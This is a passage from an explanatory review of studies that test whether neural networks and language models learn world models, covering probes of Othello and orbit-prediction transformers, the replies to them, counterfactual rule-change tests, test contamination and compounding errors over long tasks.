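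The scores also depend on how many examples the network gets. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting the state and 0.36 for distinguishing it. With 500, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. A network that sorted sequences purely by state would score perfectly for respecting the state with any number of examples, so the drop from 0.86 to 0.58 suggests that other features of the sequences affect the transformer's answers.

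### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues suspected that these networks group together states with the same legal next moves instead of extrapolating based on the state itself. The inner positions on the line, for example, all have the same legal moves, and so do some Othello boards with different discs. Telling such states apart does little to improve a network's next-token predictions at any one step.

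The researchers first took networks trained on a million games and fine-tuned them to predict the complete board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the real boards. The networks were recovering enough of the board to work out the next move.

They then split the second score into one part for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and another for pairs whose legal moves differ. A network that groups states by their legal moves should do worse on the first part.

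| Network | Line: same moves | Line: different moves | Othello: same moves | Othello: different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All ten gaps go in the predicted direction, and the researchers report that they are statistically significant. However, the networks only tend to group states with the same legal moves, and they still separate many of them. Boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble each other in other ways, which could produce a gap even in a network that had never learned which moves are legal. Making the same comparison with untrained networks would have tested this.

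*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) explains why next-token training can leave the state incomplete. A *belief state* is a summary of the history that contains everything useful for predicting the whole future. A recurrent network has to compress the history into its memory at every step, but a transformer can go back to earlier tokens, so it can predict each next token perfectly without ever forming such a summary. In Othello, it could work out only what matters for the current move, then return to the list of moves for the next one.

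To fix this, Teoh and colleagues add a second training task, in which the transformer must also make its next final-layer activations $h_{t+1}$ predictable from its current ones, $h_t$, and the next token $X_{t+1}$. They prove that if the transformer does both tasks perfectly, $h_t$ is a belief state. This is because if $h_t$ gives the right probabilities for the next token, and $h_t$ plus that token gives $h_{t+1}$, then repeating the two steps generates the entire future from $h_t$ alone.

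This account fits the transformer's last place on the line. It fits Othello less well, where all five architectures show the same grouping.

### Scores and performance on useful tasks

Predicting coin-toss labels is an artificial task, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks on three natural questions about the board: whether there are more black or white discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edges.

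Next-token training improved every architecture's accuracy on every question. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first question, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. Yet the transformer was the network whose Othello scores did not improve. It learned something from predicting moves that was useful for new questions about the board, but the probe did not detect it.

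The paper nevertheless concludes that better scores are strongly linked to better transfer. It divides the first rescaled score by one minus the second, and reports that this ratio has correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 with accuracy on the three questions.

But they report the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives almost exactly the same values, but negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse on the new questions. The untrained RNN strongly affects this result because its near-random answers give it a ratio of about 23, while the other networks' ratios lie between 1.4 and 4.5. Without it, the correlations are still negative, at roughly −0.4 to −0.6. The score for respecting the state, used alone, correlates positively with performance on the new questions, at about 0.5 to 0.8. Ten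 networks are too few to settle whether the probe predicts transfer, but the combined ratio is not evidence that it does.

### From orbits to gravity

In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and wrote the planets' positions over time as a sequence of tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these tokens, and it learned to predict the next one.

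Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems ($R^2$ above 0.9999). When it continued an orbit for 100 steps, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stood still.

The state here consists of continuous quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so the researchers adapted the probe. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the network on small datasets whose labels were weighted sums of the state variables, and compared the copies' predictions with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The copies often gave nearly the same answer for two orbits whose states were far apart, and unlike answers for two orbits whose states almost matched.

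They then tried a quantity that physicists care about, the gravitational force between a planet and its star:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

For a closer look, they fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in 9,000 systems with one planet each. They used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits given numbers, on its predictions for other systems. They repeated the search on five random samples and got five formulas:

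| Sample | Formula that fits the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. The same search found the correct law all five times when it was run on the predictions of a model that received the true state.

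The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample. The table is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers. If the predictions are just bad, it will fit different noise in each sample. The formulas confirm that the network did not apply Newton's law, but we can infer little from them about what it did instead.

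The researchers also trained another transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with masses of the same order, in case the first had failed because its planets were so light that their star hardly moved. They made the test easier by giving the new model two labelled points from each orbit it had to complete. The results were just as poor. The formula this time was $m_1/e^{r}$, in which the force shrinks with distance but at the wrong rate.

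### The same question for general language models

Newton's law appears many times in a general language model's training data, so the test is whether the model uses the law where it applies. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested three reasoning models from the first half of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt.

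Each prompt gave a planet's coordinates at 450 moments, with the sun at the origin, and the size of the force at ten of them, labeled only as "outcomes". The model had to fill in the missing forces. The researchers repeated this for five solar systems. Within each system the masses are fixed, so the force times the squared distance is constant. A model that guessed this law would need only one of the ten examples to work out all the missing values.

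Most of the predictions were poor. The experiment was small and used only one wording of the prompt. It tested whether a model recognises a known law in unlabelled numbers, which is a different ability from learning the law from orbits. The three models are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published the same test for their successors.

### A reply that changes the training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the orbit network failed and blame three choices in its training.

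Liu and colleagues first object to the tokens. Each token stands for one of 7,000 intervals and starts training with a random list of numbers, so two neighbouring intervals are initially as unrelated as two at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn their order from the data. To check whether the published network had learned it, they fitted a weighted sum of each token's numbers to its true coordinate. The fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit passed through this map came out as four fuzzy clouds.

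To find out what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With $V$ intervals and $D$ training tokens, the error of the map followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

Under this formula, a tester who doubles the number of intervals needs about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With 7,000 intervals, adding more data helped less and less, but cutting the number of intervals to 128 greatly improved the map.

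They call a poor map a "deal breaker", since a network can't compute distances without representing where things are. That seems too strong. The orbit network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must encode a good deal about where the tokens lie, perhaps in its later layers or in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

The alternative is to feed in the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to instability. When a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. Tokens limit these errors because each prediction must be one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the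 right amount of noise, plain numbers beat tokens at every dataset size.

Even then, the network did not become Newtonian. The third change was to shorten its view of the past. In Newton's mechanics, the last two positions of a planet are enough to calculate the next:

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\,\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of a star of mass $M$ over the time step $\Delta t$. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers that could see only two positions, and compared them with others that could see 100. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse that the planet follows:

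| Positions visible | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that sees only a few past positions seems to calculate forces, as Newton would, while the one that sees many seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler would. Networks that see an intermediate number showed a gradual transition between the two methods.

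### What the reply settles

Much of the original failure came from the way the researchers wrote down the data, so the result does not show that transformers are unable to learn Newtonian forces. Vafa had not claimed that they were, and told MIT that the team's question was only "have they done it so far?" Still, many readers probably took the failure as a limit of the architecture.

But these results strengthen the more general claim that excellent prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned the underlying law. The transformers with access to 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than those with access to two, because a fit to many points suffers less from noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the Keplerian fit over Newton's law. The researchers obtained the Newtonian model by restricting the transformer to two positions, and they chose that limit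 because they already knew the form of the law.

Their setting is also easier, because they simulated one planet at a time around a star whose mass never changed. In the original data, stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the sun, and a network had to infer the mass from the planet's path. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity, but calculating how sharply its path bends takes a third. A transformer limited to two positions could not have predicted the original orbits accurately, so this remedy does not apply to them as it stands.

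The evidence also differs in kind, because Liu and colleagues used linear probes rather than fine-tuning their networks on a new task. By the equation above, the star's pull is roughly a weighted sum of three positions, two that the network takes as input and one that it outputs. If a network predicts the third position well from the other two, a linear probe will therefore almost inevitably be able to read the force from it. Such a representation would hardly count as emergent by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. It remains unknown whether the short-view network would apply Newton's law to a new problem. Liu and colleagues only speculate that it would generalise better.

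### A reply that blames the test

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, make the opposite case. They argue that the network had learned much of the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed it. They repeated the orbit experiment and tried to recover the force in several ways, on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data:

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
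|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Before fine-tuning, the network's activations contained far more information about the force than the raw positions did, but most of that information was gone afterward. The early layers barely changed. In the deeper layers, the activations became much less similar to the originals, and individual neurons tracked the planet's speed and distance less well. The star's mass remained as readable as before.

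Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data. In their fine-tuning set, every star has the mass of the sun, so the network can reduce its error without keeping its general knowledge. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system but not the five formulas, for which Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

The fine-tuning also used a higher learning rate than in the original. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the network. It was 0.001, five times the 0.0002 that Vafa, Chang and colleagues chose after trying rates up to 0.0005. The higher rate could well erase more of what the model had already learned.

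The unchanged network also did not contain Newton's law in full. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's output gave $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover term made of sines. This was the best of several candidates, some of which had no inverse square. On the real planets, the probe did badly for Venus, where the correlation was about 0.4, and misjudged the size of the force on Uranus by about 70%. A correlation of 0.91 means the probe accounts for about 83% of the variation in the force, which is in line with what Liu and colleagues found in their long-view networks. Both teams therefore found an approximate force in networks without a shortened view.

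Fine-tuning can mislead in the other direction too. Internò and colleagues also studied networks that predicted simulated supernovae poorly. A linear probe for the energy of the gas failed on the unchanged networks, with an average error of 140%. After fine-tuning the whole network, the error was 18%. A tester who saw only the second figure would have concluded that the network already knew physics it had in fact learned during the test.

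Vafa, Chang and colleagues could answer that they set out to measure how a network learns, and that knowledge which disappears during ordinary fine-tuning is of little use to anyone who wants to adapt the network. That justifies using the probe to test whether a network's knowledge is useful for new tasks, but a failed test alone doesn't show that the network never represented the law. To conclude that, a tester would also need to probe the unchanged network and compare several learning rates. Neither reply repeats the full procedure with 100 small datasets, so we don't yet know whether a network that represents the force accurately would pass it.

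## Altering a problem the model can already solve

Retraining a network requires access to its internal numbers, which companies rarely give outsiders for their strongest models. Anyone who can prompt a model can run a simpler test, which is to change a problem the model already solves and check whether it also solves the altered version.

A tester can replace a problem's names, numbers or wording without changing its rules, and a model that has learned the rules should do as well as before. The tester can also change a rule and state the new one in the prompt, which researchers call a *counterfactual task*. The model doesn't have to work out the new rule for itself, as it does in some other tests. Changing the rule changes the right answer, so a model that keeps giving the old answer is relying on what it learned in training instead of the rule it was given.

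### One match, altered twice

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models to name the winner of a soccer shootout. Two teams shoot five times each, every hit scores a point, and the team with more points wins. The prompt gave these rules and listed the ten shots.

Suppose Team A hits three times and misses twice, while Team B hits twice and misses three times. The same match can appear in three versions:

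| Version | Change | Team A | Team B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 3 | 2 | A |
| Changed names | Each hit earns an ice cream instead of a point | 3 | 2 | A |
| Changed rule | A team scores when it misses | 2 | 3 | B |

The counting is equally easy in all three. Albright and colleagues gave each model 100 randomly generated matches per version. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models, including a further version in which the lowest score wins:

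| Model | Original | Ice cream | Misses score | Lowest score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 81 | 87 | 48 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94 | 95 | 89 | 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 99 | 91 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The score gap is a model's score on the original problem minus its score on the altered one. When misses count toward the score, the gap is 33 points for Gemma 2 and 5 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

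A different 100 matches would have given slightly different scores. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two scores as fractions, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of matches, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}.$$

The standard error of the gap for Claude 3.5 Haiku is 3.9 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −3 to 13 points, so the changed rule may have made no difference. For Gemma 2 the interval runs from about 21 to 45 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a model that errs in 3% of matches has about a one in twenty chance of getting all of 100 matches right.

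Halving the interval takes four times as many matches. Using the same matches in every version keeps an unusually easy batch from favouring one version.

A gap is easier to interpret next to the score of a model that ignores the change entirely. When misses score, such a model names the wrong winner in every match except a tie. Two teams that each hit with probability one half tie in

$$\frac{\binom{10}{5}}{2^{10}}=\frac{252}{1024}\approx 25\%$$

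of matches. Gemma 2's 48% is well above that, so it seems to have applied the new rule some of the time. In the ice cream version, a model that ignores the change loses nothing.

The original version also serves as a control for bad wording. According to the prompt, each team shoots five times in a match, but a team can shoot only once in a match. This contradiction could confuse a model that knows what to do with the scores, but it should do so in every version, so the gap between the model's results on the original and altered versions is a better guide than its result on the altered version alone.

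Albright and colleagues also added three solved examples to each prompt. DeepSeek-R1's score when misses count fell from 100% to 88%, but the average score of all 14 models on ordinary soccer fell nearly as much, from 96% to 85%. DeepSeek-R1's drop therefore doesn't show that it had trouble with the unusual rule.

### Changing only the numbers

Researchers at LAION, a German non-profit for open AI research, built a test on an even simpler problem. Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is $M+1$, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) made four versions that differ only in the numbers, all seven or lower. They ran each version at least 30 times on each model, with several prompt wordings.

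The first models tested date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o was right 58.9% of the time on average, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. Most of the others scored below 40%, and several never gave a right answer.

The averages don't show how much accuracy varied between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. With 30 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so chance does not explain a difference this large. A model that had learned the rule "add one to the number of sisters" would have done about equally well on all four versions.

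To find out which step caused the failures, Nezhurina and colleagues asked three easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the original question, $M+1$. Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on all three, and the differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models could evidently read the numbers, add one and count Alice as a girl, but they couldn't reliably combine these steps to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has.

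The main weakness of this design, which Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge, is that four versions of the problem are too few to tell much about how a model would do with other numbers. More trials would not fix this, because running one version 60 times gives a precise score only for that version.

For reasoning models, they moved to less widely known problems, in case the originals had entered the training data. One replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends and has six versions. Most of these models did better than ordinary ones, but their scores bore little relation to their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

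| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best, averaging above 70% on the friends problem and two harder ones. Their scores varied little between versions of each problem. Both models are from 2024 or early 2025.

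Two older tests use the same approach. GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in 2024, turns grade-school word problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. It became known for the large drops in accuracy when the researchers added an irrelevant clause to a problem. Changing only the names and numbers lowered accuracy much less. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled those changes well, so GSM-Symbolic is not good evidence that strong models break down on simple problems.

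The other test uses Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle. Researchers at Arizona State University replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast" without changing the logic. Ordinary language models solved almost none of the renamed puzzles. In 2024, o1-preview solved nearly all the normal puzzles and about half of the renamed ones. Because a solver has to ignore the usual meaning of words like "attack", this alteration tests resistance to misleading names as well as knowledge of the rules.

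### Test problems in the training data

An altered problem is useful partly because the model is less likely to have seen it. If the original was in the training data, the model may have memorised the answer, and its score on the original will then overstate how well it follows the rules. The gap between its scores on the original and altered problems therefore reflects both memorisation and how well it follows the rules. Once altered versions are public, later models may train on those too, and the gap can close even if the models don't understand the rules any better.

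Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that this happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, the month after the Alice problem became public. The model answered all four versions correctly almost every time, and also did so when Bob took Alice's place. Its score fell sharply on a version with both Alice and Bob, which the team had not yet published.

To see whether training on the problem could produce this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. Before fine-tuning, the model got almost no answers right on the original problem. Afterward, it got nearly all right on most versions and did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did badly on the problem that included both Alice and Bob.

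The experiment shows that leaked problems could explain Claude's results, but not that they do. A month is very little time for a new problem to reach a model's training data. The problem with two named people may also be harder, even though the answer is still $M+1$.

How much a leak helps depends on the kind of training. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on the test questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and compared training on the official training questions with training on the test questions themselves:

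| Method | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 23.6% | 64.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 74.0% |

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and an algorithm makes the ones that reach correct final answers more likely. Training this way on the test itself gave no advantage. Chen and colleagues infer that the test no longer measures how well such models generalise.

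Another possibility is that Qwen2.5 had already seen many of the test questions before the experiment. The researchers reject this because training raised the model's score above the initial 68.8%. That rise doesn't rule it out, because a model that has already seen some of the questions can still improve.

### Changing a rule

The best-known early study of changed rules, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, took tasks that models such as GPT-4 did well and altered one assumption in each. One task was addition in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. Another was to decide whether a chess opening was legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places, which rules out the common first move of a knight to f3.

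The models did consistently worse on the altered tasks, though usually better than chance. They may not have understood the altered rule, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check. It asks an easy question that a model can answer only if it has understood the change, such as what number follows 8 in base nine, or where the knights now start. If a model passes the check and still fails the task, unclear wording is probably not the cause.

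The check cannot rule out that the altered task is harder. Someone who understands base nine perfectly will still add more slowly and make more slips in it than in base ten, for lack of practice. The models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in nine or eleven. This fits the idea that the models rely on familiar examples, but it also means that the gap in scores between the two versions combines failures to apply the new rule with slips in applying it.

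### Programs in which plus means minus

Computer programs avoid some of this trouble, because swapping the meanings of two symbols doesn't change the length of the calculation. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses programs written in a simplified version of the programming language C. Each prompt contains a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and the model has to predict the final value of every variable.

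The researchers altered the rules in two ways. In the *swapped* version, familiar symbols exchange meanings, so "+" means subtraction and "<" means "greater than". In the *invented* version, characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual symbols, and the rules define each one.

They first checked that the models could read the rules. Given a formal rule, a model had to choose the right description in plain English from five options, or the other way round. Most models were almost perfect. They also measured each model's score with the ordinary rules in the prompt, which separates the effect of strange rules from that of a long, technical prompt. The results below are percentages for 162 short programs by human authors:

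| Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Swapped symbols | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B), told to write out steps | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The first three models in the table got nearly every program wrong when the meanings were swapped, as would a model that ignored the swap. They did much better with the invented symbols, so they could look up an unfamiliar meaning and use it. They struggled when they already knew a different meaning for the symbol. This is the study's strongest evidence that training can override an explicit rule, because difficulty with new rules in general would have lowered accuracy on both versions.

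The results also depend on how the researchers wrote the rules. The table shows scores with a notation that breaks a program into very small steps. With a coarser notation for the same language, QwQ 32B's score on the swapped programs rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. Both sets of rules define the same behaviour, so neither score measures only whether a model can set aside what it learned.

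Predicting every variable takes many steps, and a model can fail at any of them. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore asked only whether a program runs or stops with an error and, if it stops, which rule it breaks. Each of 491 valid programs has five faulty copies, one for each type of error: dividing by zero, taking a remainder after division by zero, using an undeclared variable, and placing either of two loop commands outside a loop.

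The three strongest open models tested classified 97% to 99% of short programs correctly under ordinary rules. With swapped symbols they scored 71% to 81%, a drop of 18 to 27 points. Those scores are consistent with following the new rules most of the time, but also with ignoring them. Of the six kinds of program, only the one with a division by zero depends directly on a swapped symbol, because "*" now means division. A model that read every symbol in the usual way would call that program valid but could still classify the other five kinds correctly, for a score of about $5/6$, or 83%.

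Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell when symbols were swapped. One of the three models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, also scored 98% with invented symbols and the coarser notation, but only 77% with swapped ones. This matches the pattern in the earlier study. Across all their models, however, invented symbols lowered scores more than swapped ones did, with a median loss of 32 points compared with 19. The invented version also changes the loop commands, so it affects more kinds of error.

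The scoring is also strict about rule numbers. In one program, the model correctly reported a remainder after division by zero but cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23, so its answer counted as wrong. Errors like this lower the score without showing that the model misunderstood the program.

### Mathematics problems with made-up rules

Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to the MATH problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a mathematical rule in each problem, replaced it with a false one, and wrote a new solution. The researchers then tested two small Qwen2.5 models they had trained on MATH with reinforcement learning. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% on a standard set to 41.2% on the altered set, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

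The paper doesn't report the number of altered problems, so we cannot calculate the exact margin of error. But even with only 100 problems in each set, the margin for the larger model would be about 13 points, far less than its gap of 33.6. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the gap, and flawed problems are a more serious concern.

Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. If those rates hold for the whole set, at most about 12% of the problems are ambiguous or unsolvable, which is too few to explain most of the gap. But the students did not check whether Gemini's solutions were correct. Also, the standard score covers the full set of problems, while the altered problems come from a subset, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty.

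The published examples suggest further problems. In one, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and the model has to evaluate

$$\frac{3x-2}{x-2}$$

at $x=0$. The expected answer is 3, because $3\times(0-2)=-6$ and $-6/-2=3$. The model answered 1, which is right under the usual order. It may have ignored the new rule, as Chen and colleagues believe. But many people treat "$3x$" as a single quantity rather than as a multiplication still to be carried out, and on that reading the answer is 1 even under the new rule.

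In another example, the premise is that one finds the number of divisors of 12 by adding certain values instead of multiplying them, which gives 5. But 12 has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), whatever formula one uses. Unlike the order of operations, the number of divisors isn't a convention that people could change. A model that answers 6 may be rejecting a false premise, but the test counts this as a failure to reason.

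Altered rules can also make the arithmetic harder. Competition problems usually have numbers chosen to work out neatly, and a changed formula can turn a whole number into an awkward fraction. A fairer comparison would include ordinary problems with equally messy calculations. It would also have the models restate the new rule, as Wu and colleagues' check does in effect, to show whether they overlooked it or failed to apply it.

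### The same pulleys, connected differently

A tester can also keep the rules and change the situation so that a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer. Robertson and Wolff (2025) did this with pulleys in *LLM world models are mental*. A pulley system's *mechanical advantage* is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. It depends on how the ropes and pulleys connect, but it is usually higher in systems with more pulleys, so counting pulleys is a tempting shortcut.

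The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2023 or 2024. They received each diagram as code in TikZ, a language for drawing figures. Some diagrams contained pulleys that redirected the rope without adding to the mechanical advantage.

In the first study, the models estimated a mechanical advantage between 1 and 5. They were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Their estimates mainly followed the number of pulleys. After Robertson and Wolff controlled for that number and other features of the diagrams, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true value.

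In the second study, the models had to choose which had the greater mechanical advantage, a working pulley system or the same parts scattered at random. They chose the working system 80.7% of the time. They could not have found the answer by counting pulleys, because both options had the same number.

The third study used a more realistic fake, whose parts were still connected but where pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o picked the working system 55.3% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 46.3%. GPT-4o's score is slightly above chance if the 300 trials are independent, but they came from only 30 pairs of diagrams. A model that understood a pair should also have chosen correctly when the two diagrams swapped sides, and there was no sign of this consistency. In the second study, the models had probably noticed the disorder without working out how force travels through the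 rope.

This resembles the distinction test for games and street maps, because two situations look alike but have different consequences. It also avoids the main difficulty with changed rules, since the model doesn't have to accept anything false. But the format creates another difficulty, because a model must compare coordinates across many lines of code to find out what connects to what, and it can fail at this even if it understands pulleys.

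Comparing models with people would help here, but Robertson and Wolff didn't test people on the code. The psychological studies behind their design used drawings, which are much easier to follow. People might also score near chance on the code. Albright and colleagues call their shootout trivial for humans, and Nezhurina and colleagues write that adults can easily solve the Alice problem. Both claims are plausible, but neither team tested people.

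A human baseline matters most when a rule changes. If people also lose 15 points when plus means minus, a model that loses 20 has no special weakness. For a fair comparison, the people would need the same text, a similar chance to write out their steps, and enough motivation to check their work.

### Results for newer models

Nobody seems to have published results on these tests for the strongest models of 2026. Marinov and colleagues' 2026 study covers only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the newest evidence for leading models comes mostly from 2025.

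By then, reasoning models had closed several of the gaps. DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra got every shootout right in every version without solved examples. On short programs with swapped symbols, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only one to three points, close to the margin of error. So the general claim that language models cannot follow a rule that conflicts with their training is out of date. But the shootout is so short that a perfect score on it is little evidence of how a model would do on longer tasks.

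Length brings the gap back. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested programs that a language model had translated from C++, with a median of 106 lines, and randomly generated ones with a median of 794 lines. These are the results with the finer notation:

| Model | Programs | Ordinary rules | Swapped symbols | Invented symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Translated | 95% | 65% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | Randomly generated | 55% | 17% | 23% |
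| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Translated | 94% | 87% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Randomly generated | 69% | 39% | 47% |

The altered rules explain only part of the drop on the longest programs, since even Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 69% right with ordinary rules. The altered rules lowered its score by another 22 to 30 points. A small chance of slipping back to a symbol's usual meaning can do little harm in a 20-step program but ruin one with hundreds of steps. *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”*, the researchers' summary for CosmicAI, an American institute that applies AI to astronomy, describes this kind of rule-following as largely unsolved. That was a fair description of the models they tested, but whether it applies to later models is an open question.

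The closest evidence on a 2026 model comes from the chess experiment by Pleiss and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6, at its lowest reasoning setting, made more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. The rules of chess stayed the same, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a changed rule.

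## Following known rules over many steps

A model that can apply a rule once may still fail to apply it hundreds of times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes failed this way on long programs, even under ordinary rules. The model has to work out the new state after each step and use it in the next, so one mistake can make the later states wrong too.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$. If its errors are independent and it cannot repair them, it completes $T$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^T$. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of 100 correct steps is $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$. To complete 100 steps correctly 90% of the time, the model needs about 99.9% accuracy per step, and for 1,000 steps it needs about 99.99%.

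These assumptions often don't hold for real models. If a model with a 1% error rate per step corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Errors can also cluster. If a model misreads the rules in one run out of a hundred, gets every step of that run wrong, and makes no other mistakes, its accuracy per step is still 99%, but 99% of its runs are flawless. Some mistakes do no lasting harm. For example, a driver who takes a wrong turn onto a real street can still reach the destination.

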